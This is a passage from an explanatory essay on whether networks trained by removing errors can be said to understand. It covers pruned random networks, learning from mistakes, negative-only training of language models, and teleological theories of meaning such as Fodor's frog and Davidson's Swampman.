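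The network that remembered one round more than the others did so well because the others were predictable. Suppose a share *x* of the networks wins after a particular sequence of results. When the same sequence comes up again, those winners repeat their choice and about half the losers switch to it, which makes the group too large to win. The new winners are the losers who didn't switch, a share of (1 − *x*)/2. Over many repetitions this share settles at one third, so about two thirds of the networks make the same losing choice, and a network with the longer memory can learn to avoid it. The same kind of network can therefore succeed in one population and fail in another. Wakeling and Bak conclude that intelligence exists only in relation to an environment.

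They do require that, for true intelligence, feedback about success must affect how the system makes decisions. The hexapawn machine meets this condition, but Block's conversation machine doesn't, because its tapes stay the same however badly a conversation goes. Chatbots are harder to classify. Millière and Buckner point out that a language model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use, but that the model can still adjust to the prompt. Whether it meets the condition depends on whether a user's correction counts as feedback.

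A defender of the elimination argument could accept all of this and say that the matchboxes are intelligent but understand nothing. Wakeling and Bak wouldn't necessarily object, since they say their criteria avoid the controversial issues of consciousness and understanding. But we can't tell from a success rate alone why a system succeeds or fails. When Wakeling and Bak placed a network with a memory of eight rounds among 250 with a memory of four, it did no better than chance. They had to look inside the network to explain why. It had only 48 hidden units to deal with the 2⁸ = 256 possible sequences of results over eight rounds. Anyone who wants to know whether a system will keep succeeding when its environment changes has reason to look inside it.

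### Three kinds of understanding in Beckmann and Queloz

Keller and Eisenmann think it is a mistake to assume, as many arguments about machine understanding do, that a system either understands or doesn't. They argue that people also differ in how well they reason or judge what others believe, and that one kind of failure doesn't show that someone entirely lacks the ability. If understanding comes in degrees, researchers need to say what counts as a little of it and what counts as more.

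Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three kinds of understanding, each building on the one before. Conceptual understanding connects the different ways one thing can appear. State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, and can include tracking a situation as it changes. Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule that explains them all.

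They also explain how correcting a network's errors during training could produce concepts. A network that has to predict text about bridges will do better if it can tell the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge, so training strengthens that distinction. The network never learns a distinction that doesn't improve its predictions. They compare this with the philosopher John Dewey's view that we test an idea by the consequences of acting on it.

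A feature (a pattern of activity inside the network) has to pass several tests to count as a concept of the Golden Gate Bridge. It should respond whether the bridge is named, described, mentioned in another language or, if the network accepts images, shown in a photograph. Its strongest responses should occur only when the bridge is involved, since otherwise it might be a feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general. The network must also use the feature, so that artificially strengthening it changes the output in a fitting way. Some philosophers add that it must be possible to apply a concept wrongly, which raises the question of whether training can give a state inside the network the function of representing something.

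Even if researchers can work out a changing situation from a network's internal states, that isn't enough to show that the network understands it. Beckmann and Queloz discuss the objection that a program could find jet streams in the numbers of a climate model that has no separate variable for them, but nobody would say that the model understands jet streams. They answer that the case for understanding is stronger if the information has a simple form, if its arrangement mirrors the situation, and above all if changing it makes the network respond as though the situation had changed.

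Principled understanding requires a circuit that works out the right answers for a whole class of cases, including cases that weren't in the training data. Beckmann and Queloz don't count every general circuit as grasping a principle. For example, some circuits complete repeated patterns, predicting "Jordan" after "Michael" if "Michael Jordan" appeared earlier in the text. These circuits work for any pair of words, even random ones, but Beckmann and Queloz exclude them because they don't connect any facts. They also distinguish learning a principle in training from discovering a new one while working on an unfamiliar problem.

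A network can have some of these kinds of understanding and still use memorised text and shallow rules of thumb for other tasks. Beckmann and Queloz therefore ask which mechanism handles a particular task, instead of judging the network as a whole.

### Freeborn's fractured understanding

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, sets out four conditions for what he calls systematic understanding. The system must contain an adequate model of some part of its subject, and the model must track the property in question without memorising it. Stable links must connect the model to the subject, and the system must be able to use the model to work out facts about the property, at least approximately. EQUATION, the imaginary program that calculates how far objects fall, seems to meet these conditions. Its links are the conventions that its input is a time in seconds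 and its output is a distance in metres. LOOK-UP fails because it only stores measurements.

Freeborn uses the length of a description to separate memorising from modelling. Let L(D) be the length of the data written out in full, L(H) the length of a hypothesis, and L(D | H) the length of whatever still has to be written down once the hypothesis is known. The hypothesis compresses the data if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D).

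In the adding example, each answer is one of 199 numbers and takes about 7.6 bits, so a table of all 10,000 answers takes about 76,000 bits. A 100-character rule for addition takes about 800 bits and gives every answer. For numbers up to 999, the table grows to about 11 million bits, while the length of the rule hardly changes.

Compression isn't enough for understanding, because a shortcut, such as judging sums by their last digit, can compress the training data too. Freeborn therefore adds a test of robustness. The answers should stay about the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the background of a photograph or the order of two numbers in a sum. He admits that what counts as irrelevant depends on what the system's users are interested in.

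A system can meet these conditions to different degrees. Freeborn compares Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of Mars and could estimate those in between, with Johannes Kepler, who derived the positions from an elliptical orbit. He then trained two systems on some of Brahe's observations. One learned curves for the planet's position in the sky on each date. It matched the observations and filled in the gaps, but it contained no orbit. The other had to fit an ellipse. It arrived at a period of 687.05 days and an eccentricity (a measure of how far an orbit is from a circle) of about 0.096, compared with modern values of about 687 days and 0.093. The second system comes closer to Kepler's understanding, but only because Freeborn built Kepler's assumptions into it, and he accepts that how much credit the network deserves is debatable.

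The question of credit also affects another of Freeborn's examples. A network learned to assign a number to each point in space, and the points where the number was zero formed a doughnut-shaped surface, although the training data included no explicit information about holes. A separate program extracted the surface and counted one hole. Freeborn treats this program as part of the system in one place and as the investigator's tool in another. This matters because his fourth condition excludes facts that only an outside investigator works out. If the program is just a tool, the network has learned the right shape but the system can't determine how many holes it has.

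Freeborn thinks that networks often have real understanding, but it is usually fractured. His Fractured Understanding Hypothesis describes five ways this happens. A network may calculate in terms that don't match the natural variables of the subject. It may use a patchwork of local rules where one principle would do. A small, harmless change in a question may move it from one rule to another and change its answer. Some of its rules may hold only in the training data. It may also mix factors that it would need to keep separate to reuse them elsewhere.

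He expects this because a flexible network can fit its data in many ways, and step-by-step training often produces a patchwork of narrow solutions before it finds a general principle. Once the errors are small, training does little to reorganise the network unless engineers change the process, for example by penalising large weights. He also notes that much human understanding is probably patchy. Someone may be good at catching balls without any general theory of motion, but would probably miss them on the Moon, where gravity is weaker.

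The hypothesis could fit any result, since its supporters can count every success as understanding and every failure as a fracture. It is more informative when it predicts which networks will fail and how, for instance that pressure towards simplicity should make fractures less common. The table shows what several possible findings would mean under each of the two graded accounts.

| What researchers might find | Beckmann and Queloz | Freeborn |
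|---|---|---|
| The network is right only about cases in its training data | Memorised cases, with no sign of a principle | Memorisation, so no systematic understanding |
| Researchers can read a fact from its internal states, but changing those states doesn't affect its answers | Not enough, because the network doesn't seem to use them | The information is present, but nothing shows that the answers depend on it |
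| Changing an internal state changes the answers as if the subject itself had changed | Evidence of a concept, or of a model of the situation | Evidence that the answers come from an internal model |
| One compact procedure is right about a whole class of cases, including new ones | Principled understanding, if it connects the facts | A high degree of understanding |
| Several rules of thumb are each right about part of the range | Shallow mechanisms, which may exist alongside deeper ones | Real but fractured understanding, if the rules reflect the subject |
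| An irrelevant change to the question changes the answer | A sign that a shallow rule handles this task | A failed robustness test, which suggests memorising or a fracture |

Even given the most favourable findings in the table, a defender of the elimination argument could accept that a network has and uses an accurate internal model, but object that the model means nothing to the network. Freeborn doesn't try to answer this objection. He assumes that the states of a physical system can be about things if they play the right part in prediction and action. Anyone who rejects that assumption will see his conditions, and those of Beckmann and Queloz, as describing very good "as if" understanding.

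## Whether training only removes what leads to errors

The elimination argument claims that the routes to the right answers were in the network before training, and that training only removed routes to wrong ones. Anyone can check these claims against the rules that change a network's weights, without first settling what understanding is. Whether they hold depends on the kind of training, and they best describe a small network designed to learn only from mistakes.

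### A network that learns only from mistakes

In *Learning from mistakes*, Chialvo and Bak wanted to reverse a standard theory of the brain, which holds that learning happens when connections between active nerve cells grow stronger. Connections also weaken, and Chialvo and Bak suggested that some kinds of learning happen mostly through weakening. They argued that strengthening has no natural stopping point, whereas correction stops when the mistakes stop. They also argued that a beginner makes more mistakes than lucky guesses, so mistakes offer more chances to learn.

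To show that this could work, they simulated a network with three layers. Each input unit connects to every middle unit, and each middle unit connects to every output unit. Every connection starts with a random strength between 0 and 1. The task is to link each input to a particular output, and the network learns it by repeating these steps:

1. The program activates one input unit.
2. The strongest connection from that unit activates one middle unit.
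3. The strongest connection from that middle unit activates one output unit.
4. If the output is right, the program changes nothing.
5. If the output is wrong, the program weakens both connections on the path by a small amount.

Suppose input 1 should lead to output 4. Its strongest connection, at 0.97, goes to a middle unit whose two strongest connections go to output 2 (0.900) and output 4 (0.895). The network wrongly gives output 2, so the program subtracts 0.01 from both connections on the path. This lowers the connection to output 2 to 0.890, just below the connection to output 4. If the first connection is still the strongest one from input 1, the network gives output 4 next time, and the program then leaves this path unchanged. The connection to output 4 has stayed at 0.895, like the red bead in the hexapawn machine.

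In Chialvo and Bak's run, a network with 7 inputs, 300 middle units and 7 outputs learned all seven links in a few hundred steps. When they changed the links, it learned the new ones quickly too. Carbajal, Martin and Chialvo (2022) show a similar run in *Learning by mistakes in memristor networks*, with 6 inputs and 6 outputs, in which the errors disappeared after about 600 steps. They also simulated a version made of memristors, electronic components whose resistance changes under a high enough voltage. After a wrong output, a voltage raises the resistance along the path that produced it, and the network learns in much the same way.

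Both of the argument's factual claims look true of this network. With 300 middle units, there are 300 paths from any input to any output, so a right path always exists at the start. The network learns by weakening whatever path is in use until a right one comes up. Bak and Chialvo say in a later paper, *Adaptive learning by extremal dynamics and negative feedback*, that this takes about as long as searching at random for each link. They describe the basic network as a robot that searches at random and stops once it has found the correct result.

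This task also leaves nothing to generalise when the links are arbitrary. If inputs 1 to 6 lead to outputs 3, 7, 1, 1, 5 and 2, nothing follows about input 7, and a list of the seven links describes the task completely. The first set of links in Chialvo and Bak's run did have a pattern, because each input led to the output with the same number. A person who had seen six of these links would guess the seventh. The network cannot use the pattern, because each input has its own connections and nothing marks output 7 as the match for input 7.

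Bak and Chialvo did try a task based on a rule, deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The network learned this for strings of up to six digits. But the training included all 64 six-digit strings, and the network had 3,000 middle units, so it could have learned each string separately. Its success therefore doesn't show that it found the rule.

Even for this network, it is harder than it seems to say that training only removes what leads to errors. In the 1997 version, the strength that a connection loses goes to other connections leading into the same unit, so every mistake makes some connections stronger. The later paper drops this transfer, so the strengths only fall. Bak and Chialvo point out, though, that one could keep raising the strengths so that the strongest connection from each unit always stays at 1, and the network would behave exactly as before.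 Only the strongest connection from a unit carries any activity, so taking 0.01 off one connection has the same effect on the network's behavior as adding 0.01 to all its rivals.

The kind of feedback is the same however training is described. After a mistake, the feedback indicates only that the network's output was wrong, not which output would have been right.

Weakening a wrong path can also destroy a right one. Suppose inputs 1 and 2 both lead to the same middle unit, which leads to output 1. This is right for input 1 and wrong for input 2. When input 2 comes up, the program weakens the unit's connection to output 1, and input 1 may lose its right answer. Wakeling's *Order-disorder transition in the Chialvo-Bak 'minibrain' controlled by network geometry* found that this interference largely decides whether the network can learn. The network learns easily if it has more middle units than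 the number of inputs multiplied by the number of outputs, and hardly learns at all if it has fewer. For 7 inputs and 7 outputs the threshold is 49, so a network with 300 middle units is well above it. Learning by removal works here because the network starts with far more paths than it needs.

### Learning by deleting random weights

Seven arbitrary links don't require general routes, so Chialvo and Bak's network can't show whether such routes exist before training in a network that recognises photographs or translates sentences. Other experiments address this question directly. Researchers give a network random weights and, without adjusting their values, "train" it only by choosing which to delete.

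In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) gave each random weight a probability of staying in the network. They then used the usual error-reducing calculations to adjust these probabilities instead of the weights. A network for recognising handwritten digits gets about 10% right with random weights, the same as guessing. Choosing which weights to delete raised this to 95.3%. The same method reached 65.4% on small photographs of ten kinds of object.

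Two further changes, which go beyond deletion, brought the results closer to those of ordinary training. Zhou and colleagues gave every weight in a layer the same size, keeping only its sign, and scaled up the surviving weights to make up for the missing ones. Accuracy on digits rose to 98.0%, compared with 97.7% for the same network with trained weights. The best network for photographs reached 76.5%, compared with 78.3% with trained weights.

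The method soon worked on ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, gave every random weight a score and used only the top-scoring 30% in each layer. By adjusting the scores, they found 20.6 million of a large network's 69 million random weights that together classified 73.3% of the photographs correctly. A smaller network with 21.8 million trained weights did equally well, and the large network reached 78.1% when its weights were trained. In the 73.3% result, the random weights within each layer again differed only in sign. With more varied random weights, accuracy was about 68%.

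Deleted weights can return, so this isn't learning by removal alone. A weight with a low score drops out of the network, but its score keeps changing, and the weight comes back if, according to the calculations, it would reduce the error.

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proved that a large enough random network almost certainly contains a close copy of a trained network. The proof starts by imitating a single trained connection, say one with a weight of 0.37. In the random network, an input can reach the same destination through many middle units. Each route has two weights, and their product acts like the weight of one connection. If the weights are random numbers between −1 and 1, about one route in 200 has two positive weights whose product is within 0.01 of 0.37. The middle units pass on only positive signals, so such a route handles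 positive inputs, and negative inputs need another route with two negative weights. Among 1,000 middle units there should be about five routes of each kind. Keeping one of each and deleting the others leaves a pair that acts almost exactly like the trained connection. Repeating this for every connection produces the full copy, inside a random network that is twice as deep as the trained one and much wider.

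Later proofs need far fewer spare units. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate the words in a passage to one another. It also extended the result to transformers, the networks that language models use, if they omit the layers that normally keep activity within a steady range.

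*What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2021) gives practical evidence for transformers too. Its translation network reused one layer of random weights, with different deletions each time. On two translation tests, it reached 98% and 92% of trained networks' scores, but these results depended on word representations from an already trained model. With random weights throughout, the scores fell from 34.14 to 29.45 on the first test and from 25.24 to 17.29 on the second.

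All this helps defenders of the elimination argument explain how general routes to the right answers could exist before training. But Malach and colleagues' proof applies to every target network up to a certain size. If a random network contains a subnetwork that adds correctly, it also contains one that always gives an answer one too high. The right routes are present only as some of the many that deletions could leave, and finding them is most of the work. Malach and colleagues also show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method is guaranteed to find the best set of deletions in every case.

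Experiments by Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Scoring*, show how much a network's accuracy depends on which weights are deleted. They deleted 90% of the random weights in a network for recognising ten kinds of clothing. When they picked the deletions at random, the network scored 8.9%, no better than guessing. Two well-known methods that pick deletions by examining the untrained network scored 9.5% and 11.3%. When they used training to pick the deletions, the network scored 78.0%. The surviving weights kept their original random values in every case, and about the same number survived, so the difference came from which ones survived.

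The choice of deletions must therefore carry what the network has learned. Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024) argue in *No Free Prune* that deletions chosen by training amount to an extra set of adjustable numbers, a 1 or a 0 for each weight. They measure a network's effective size by adding the number of weights that remain to the information that the pattern of deletions carries about the training data.

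The choice of which weights to keep can carry a lot of information. There are 120 ways to keep 3 weights out of 10, so that choice can carry up to log₂ 120, or about 6.9 bits. Keeping 30% of 69 million weights can carry up to about 61 million bits, or 7.6 megabytes. Much of the pattern that Ramanujan and colleagues found may be accidental rather than informative about photographs, but the random weights contained no information about photographs before the selection began.

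A process can add information by removing things. When a clerk punches holes in a card, the card loses material but gains a payroll record. The card doesn't understand the payroll, and a network that holds information about photographs may not understand them either. But even if training only removed connections, it doesn't follow that training added nothing. Defenders of the elimination argument would have to explain why information added by deleting connections is less able to support understanding than information added by changing weights. This is difficult because Malach and colleagues' result implies that the two methods can produce networks that behave almost identically.

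### What an ordinary training step does

The effect of one ordinary training step on a network's answers is simple enough to derive. The network gives each possible answer *i* a score zᵢ. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The sum runs over all the possible answers, so the probabilities add up to 1. If *c* is the right answer, the usual measure of error is

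L = −log p_c = −z_c + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

This is zero if the network gives the right answer a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. The slope of the error with respect to each score is

∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 for the right answer and 0 for all the others. Training moves against the slope, so it pushes each score by yᵢ − pᵢ, multiplied by a step size.

Suppose a network gives three answers probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the first answer is right. A training step aims to change their scores by the step size times +0.8, −0.5 and −0.3. With a step size of 1, which is unrealistically large, the probabilities would become about 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23. Training changes the scores only indirectly, through the weights, so the actual changes only roughly match these amounts.

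The biggest push in a training step raises the right answer's score, even when the network is already doing well. If the network gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, the step still pushes its score up by 0.1. Chialvo and Bak's network, by contrast, changes nothing after a right answer.

The same step can also create connections. The push on a weight leading to an output unit equals the push on that unit's score multiplied by the activity arriving through the connection. If a middle unit has an activity of 0.5, the weights from it to the three output units change by +0.4, −0.25 and −0.15, times the step size. If the weight to the first output unit was zero before the step, the step has added a connection. The program also changes the weights further back, and over many steps the middle units come to respond to different things than they did at the start.

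One could still describe the effect on the scores as removal. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so pushes of +0.8, −0.5 and −0.3 have the same effect as pushes of 0, −1.3 and −1.1, which lower only the wrong answers' scores. The same ambiguity affects Chialvo and Bak's connections. But this description doesn't apply to the weights deeper in the network, where adding the same number to all of them would usually change the answers. It also obscures the source of the information, because the program must already have the right answer to lower the scores of all the others.

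Training has to work differently when the only feedback is that the network's answer was wrong. Suppose the network gives the second answer. The training program can lower p₂, whose slope is p₂(1 − p₂) with respect to its own score and −p₂pᵢ with respect to any other. Moving against these slopes pushes the three scores by +0.10, −0.25 and +0.15. Dividing by the common factor p₂ = 0.5 gives +0.2, −0.5 and +0.3.

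The right answer gains something, but the third answer, which is also wrong, gains more. The program has no information about either, so it divides the gains according to the probability the network already gave each one. With a step size of 1 and the common factor left out, the probabilities become about 0.26, 0.32 and 0.43, so the most probable answer is now a different wrong one. If the network gives the third answer next and the program penalises that too, the right answer's probability rises to about 0.33.

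If a program only penalises wrong answers, a network choosing among three answers should eventually learn the right one, because that is the only one the program never penalises. But a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every position. If the right token starts with a probability of one in a million, it gains almost nothing when the program penalises a different one. So learning from mistakes alone should work when the network already gives the right answer a reasonable chance, and fail otherwise.

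### Training language models on wrong answers only

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tried negative-only learning on two language models that could already do some mathematics. Each model wrote eight answers to each of 7,500 training problems from a collection called MATH, and an automatic check marked every answer right or wrong. One version used only the wrong answers and made the tokens in them less likely. Another used only the right answers and made their tokens more likely. For comparison, they trained the models with PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning methods that use both right and wrong answers.

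The table shows the percentage of problems that one of the models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, got right in a single try and at least once in 256 tries. The problems were new ones from MATH and those from AIME 2025, a difficult competition for school students.

| Further training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME, 1 try | AIME, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
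| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

Training on wrong answers alone raised the first-try score on MATH by 12.5 points, nearly as much as PPO did with both right and wrong answers. The AIME score also rose, from 46.7% to 53.3%, but this is weaker evidence because the competition has only 30 problems, so the rise amounts to two problems.

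The 256-try column for MATH supports the elimination argument's account of this stage. Before the extra training, the model could already find a right answer to 96.9% of the problems within 256 tries. Afterwards the figure was the same, but the right answer came up on the first try much more often, because the training had made the wrong routes less likely. Zhu and colleagues conclude that this method refines what a model already knows and doesn't introduce entirely new behaviour. They also note that the method makes no further changes once the errors stop, as in Chialvo and Bak's network.

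Their other model, Qwen3-4B, more clearly had the ability beforehand. It has a thinking mode, in which it writes out long reasoning before it answers, and a non-thinking mode. In thinking mode it solved 94.5% of the MATH problems on the first try. After Zhu and colleagues trained it on wrong answers in non-thinking mode, its score in that mode reached 94.0%. Training on right answers alone did not improve the score.

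The slopes show why training on right answers can give worse results. Making one right answer more likely makes all the others less likely, including right answers that reach the result in a different way. The model settles on the methods it happened to use first. That may help on the first try, but it leaves the model with fewer alternatives when those methods fail, and the score for 256 tries drops from 96.9% to 91.2%. Penalising a wrong answer spreads its probability over all the alternatives. Zhu and colleagues got the best balance by using both kinds of answer and giving the right ones a tenth of the weight. This matched PPO's 76.6% on the first try and reached 96.7% in 256 tries, so strengthening right answers a little did help.

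Both models come from the same family and were good at mathematics before the experiment. Zhu and colleagues recommend methods like theirs for models that already have strong abilities, as one would expect from the slopes.

### Which stages of training fit the argument

The models in that experiment had abilities to refine because they had already learned to predict text. The elimination argument doesn't fit text prediction, because each training step raises the score of the correct next token, whether or not that score was already high. Training on examples of good responses usually works the same way, so the argument doesn't fit that stage either.

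Penalties for wrong answers could not have replaced these stages. A model with random weights and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 50,000, so it would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts. An automatic check would mark almost everything the model wrote as wrong, and penalising one string of gibberish would only make other gibberish slightly more likely.

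Reinforcement learning only partly fits the idea that training removes what leads to errors. GRPO, for example, compares each answer with the average for all answers to the same problem and scales the difference. If a model gets two out of eight right, each right answer counts for about +1.73 and each wrong one for about −0.58, so training makes right answers more likely as well as wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Because the method depends on the model finding a right answer now and then, the claim that the right routes already existed is often close to the truth, but the claim that training only removed the others is true only of the penalties.

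Ordinary training can also remove what a network has learned. For example, a network learning arithmetic on a clock face can lose the answers it had memorised. The same rule that increases the weights also reduces some of them, without a separate instruction to delete the answers.

The argument's factual claims therefore fail for the stages in which a chatbot acquires most of its abilities. Defenders could respond by applying the argument only to a final stage that penalises wrong answers. They could say that if a model didn't understand algebra after learning to predict text, making its wrong answers less likely wouldn't have changed that. This is more plausible, but it assumes that the model didn't already understand algebra, and a description of the final stage can't show that.

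## Whether being corrected gives a network's states a meaning

The holes in a payroll card are about wages only because people read them that way. Defenders of the elimination argument can say the same about a trained network, whose states lead to right answers but get their meaning from people. Some philosophers disagree because they think a history of correction can make a state be about something. If they are right, removing errors helps to create meaning. Others think correction is too crude to do this. Test scores can't settle the question, because both sides can agree about every answer a network gives.

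### Two properties that always occur together

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argues in *Against Darwinism* that a history of selection can't explain what a frog is snapping at. His example is a frog that snaps at flies, but also at other small, dark, moving things. Suppose that all such things in its pond are flies. A frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at anything small, dark and moving will then catch the same meals, so natural selection can't favour one over the other. The history of selection therefore fits "flies" and "ambient black nuisances" equally well as descriptions of the frog's target.

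Fodor contrasts natural selection with a grandmother who breeds zinnias for the market. The zinnias that sell best also happen to have the most elaborate roots, but she is selecting for price because that is what she has in mind. Natural selection has no intentions to settle which of two linked properties it selects for, and it can't separate them as a scientist could, by varying one while holding the other fixed. Fodor sees the same problem in theories that explain an animal's behaviour by its past rewards.

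The problem is easy to reproduce in a network. Suppose engineers train one to recognise cows, and grass appears in every training photograph of a cow and in no others. One unit has an activity of 1 when there is a cow and 0 otherwise, and another does the same for grass. Their connections to the output "cow" have weights w₁ and w₂. In each training step, the correction at the output is the same for both weights, so they could change differently only if the activities arriving through them differed. Those activities are equal in every photograph, so the two weights always change by the same amount. If w₁ starts at 0.3 and w₂ at 0.1, they might reach 2.3 and 2.1, but the gap stays at 0.2 however many mistakes the program corrects.

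A real network doesn't start with a cow unit and a grass unit, and it may develop one more easily than the other. A patch of green is simpler to detect than the shape of a cow, so the network may rely mostly on grass. But this reliance would come from the network's design and starting weights, since the corrections favor neither cows nor grass.

Unlike natural selection, the engineers have a goal. They want the network to find cows, so they will call it a mistake if the network answers "cow" to an empty meadow. But the training program uses only the photographs and their labels. If the engineers had wanted a grass detector and used the same photographs and labels, they would have got the same weights.

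Several philosophers replied to Fodor that two traits can always occur together even though only one does any good. In the London Review of Books' *Letters* (2007), Simon Blackburn points out that animals with eyes carry a little extra weight, because eyes contain proteins called crystallins. Only the sight helps them survive. In the same issue, Tim Lewens uses the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction to say that there is selection *of* both traits but selection *for* sight alone, because only sight causes the animals' success.

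Lewens suggests dyeing polar bears green. If they did just as well, this would be evidence that white fur had merely come along with warm fur. He admits that the test couldn't separate being white from matching the snow, because the dye changes both. In *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution*, Harnad (2009) makes a similar point about an animal rewarded for choosing a green triangle. It may be choosing green things, triangles, or only things that are both, and a researcher can find out by offering it other shapes and colours, which Harnad regards as normal science.

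Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, answering critics of *What Darwin Got Wrong*, accept that some traits cause success and others only accompany it, but they deny that the theory of natural selection can explain the difference. Fodor also accepts that the structure of a mechanism can settle what it sorts for. In Sober's example, a sieve with round holes lets through only red pebbles, because all the round pebbles in the batch happen to be red. The sieve sorts by shape, since a round green pebble would pass too. Similarly, a trained network's weights determine how it would respond to a cow on a beach, whatever its training left undecided.

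### Meaning from a history of correction

A theory of meaning has to explain how a state can be wrong, so a state can't simply mean whatever it responds to. Suppose you glimpse crumpled paper blowing down the street and take it for a cat. If a state meant whatever causes it, yours would mean "cat or crumpled paper", and you wouldn't have made a mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

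According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, teleological theories hold that what a mental state represents depends at least partly on functions, which usually come from a history of selection. A heart, for example, has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping it, and a heart that stops beating still has this function but fails to perform it. A mental state can likewise fail to perform its function, which makes misrepresentation possible.

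The philosopher Fred Dretske starts with what he calls indication. A ringing doorbell indicates that somebody is at the door only as long as nothing else, such as a squirrel, sets it off. For Dretske, a state represents something if it has the *function* of indicating that thing. It gets this function when evolution or learning recruits it to control behaviour because of what it indicates. After that, the state can misrepresent by occurring when the thing it is supposed to indicate is absent.

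Ruth Millikan argues instead that a state's meaning depends on what uses the state. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and the other beavers dive for cover. The splash means danger because diving at a splash helped earlier beavers only when there was danger. Many splashes may have been false alarms, as long as enough were real to make diving worthwhile. Similarly, Millikan says the frog's state means "frog food" because snapping fed earlier frogs only when they caught food. A frog that snaps at a pellet has therefore made a mistake.

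Karen Neander, who also defends a teleological theory, disagrees about the frog. Its visual system can't detect whether something is nutritious, so evolution can't have selected it for responding to nutrition. It responds to small, dark, moving things, and Neander thinks its state represents something small, dark and moving. On her view, a frog that snaps at a passing pellet sees it correctly, but a brain-damaged frog that snaps at an experimenter's hand misperceives the hand.

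Identifying which trait caused the success doesn't settle this dispute. Frogs with these detectors did well because the detectors responded to small, dark, moving things and because those things were food. The same problem arises if the cow network has come to rely on grass and answers "cow" when shown an empty meadow. Millikan and Neander agree that a history of selection can give a state a meaning, but they would disagree about what the state behind this answer means. By Millikan's reasoning, it means "cow", since it led to right answers in training only when there was a cow, so the state is wrong here. By Neander's, it means "grass" and is right about the grass, although the network's answer is wrong.

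Training isn't natural selection, but these theories seldom require it. Dretske accepted conditioning, and Justin Garson has proposed that keeping some things and losing others should count as selection even if nothing copies what remains. The hexapawn machine and Chialvo and Bak's network learn this way, so if Garson is right, elimination alone can produce functions.

But something can have a function without having a meaning, as hearts do. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleological theories explain what the states of an already organised system represent, but not how a system comes to be organised to use its states this way. The red bead left in Gardner's box may have the function of producing a capture, but no other part of the machine uses it as information about the position, because the operator matches the position to the box. In a large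 network, later layers do use the states of earlier ones, so teleological theories give much more reason to attribute meaning to its states than to those of the matchboxes.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the training of language models meets the teleological requirement. Training differs from evolution in that a program calculates which way to change each weight, whereas mutations are random. This difference seems unimportant if the requirement is only that a state is there because of what it helped the system do. A bigger difficulty is deciding what a language model's states helped it do. Training scored the model's predictions of text, so the function of its states might be to track patterns in text, or to track things such as cows and sums as a way of predicting text.

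If a teleological theory is right, the elimination argument's fourth premise is true but misleading. It is true that removing one wrong route adds no understanding of why that route was wrong. But a long history of such removals can set a standard by which the network's states are right or wrong, and on these theories a state comes to be about something by being subject to such a standard.

### A duplicate with no history

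In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of himself. This Swampman would walk into Davidson's house and talk about philosophy, and Davidson's friends wouldn't notice any difference. But he has no history of evolution or learning, so none of his parts has a function. According to teleological theories, he has no beliefs or desires and isn't thinking about anything, which many people find hard to believe.

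Dretske answers with a similar story, in which a storm in a junkyard assembles a duplicate of his old Toyota Tercel. The duplicate is perfect except that its fuel gauge doesn't move as the tank empties. Nobody designed this gauge to measure fuel, so it isn't broken, even though our first reaction is to say it is. Dretske thinks we should distrust our first reaction to Swampman for the same reason. Millikan and Neander compare thought with water. A liquid that looked and tasted just like water wouldn't be water if it turned out not to be H₂O. Likewise, if having a certain history is part of what thinking is, Swampman only seems to think.

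Nicholas Shea offers a compromise, which Landau and Keren (2026) apply to AI in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. Swampman's states have no settled meaning when he first appears, but they acquire one as he interacts with the world and learns from feedback. On this view, a system's states can have meaning without an evolutionary past, and a trained network's states could too.

Networks that researchers trained only by deleting some of their random weights come close to a real Swampman. The subnetwork that could classify photographs was there by chance before the deletions, and its weights were the same afterwards. Teleological theories imply that its states meant nothing before the selection and could mean something after it, though only its history had changed. On these theories, the removal of rival routes is a possible source of meaning, not a reason to deny it as in the elimination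 argument.

Swampman therefore creates a problem for the elimination argument whether or not he understands English. If he understands it from his first moment, then a system can understand regardless of how it came about, so we can't conclude that a network lacks understanding just because training eliminated its errors. If he doesn't, then a system's history matters to whether it understands, and a trained network has a history. Defenders of the argument could still say that training is the wrong kind of history, but they would need to explain what the right kind has that training lacks.

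### Separating what training left together

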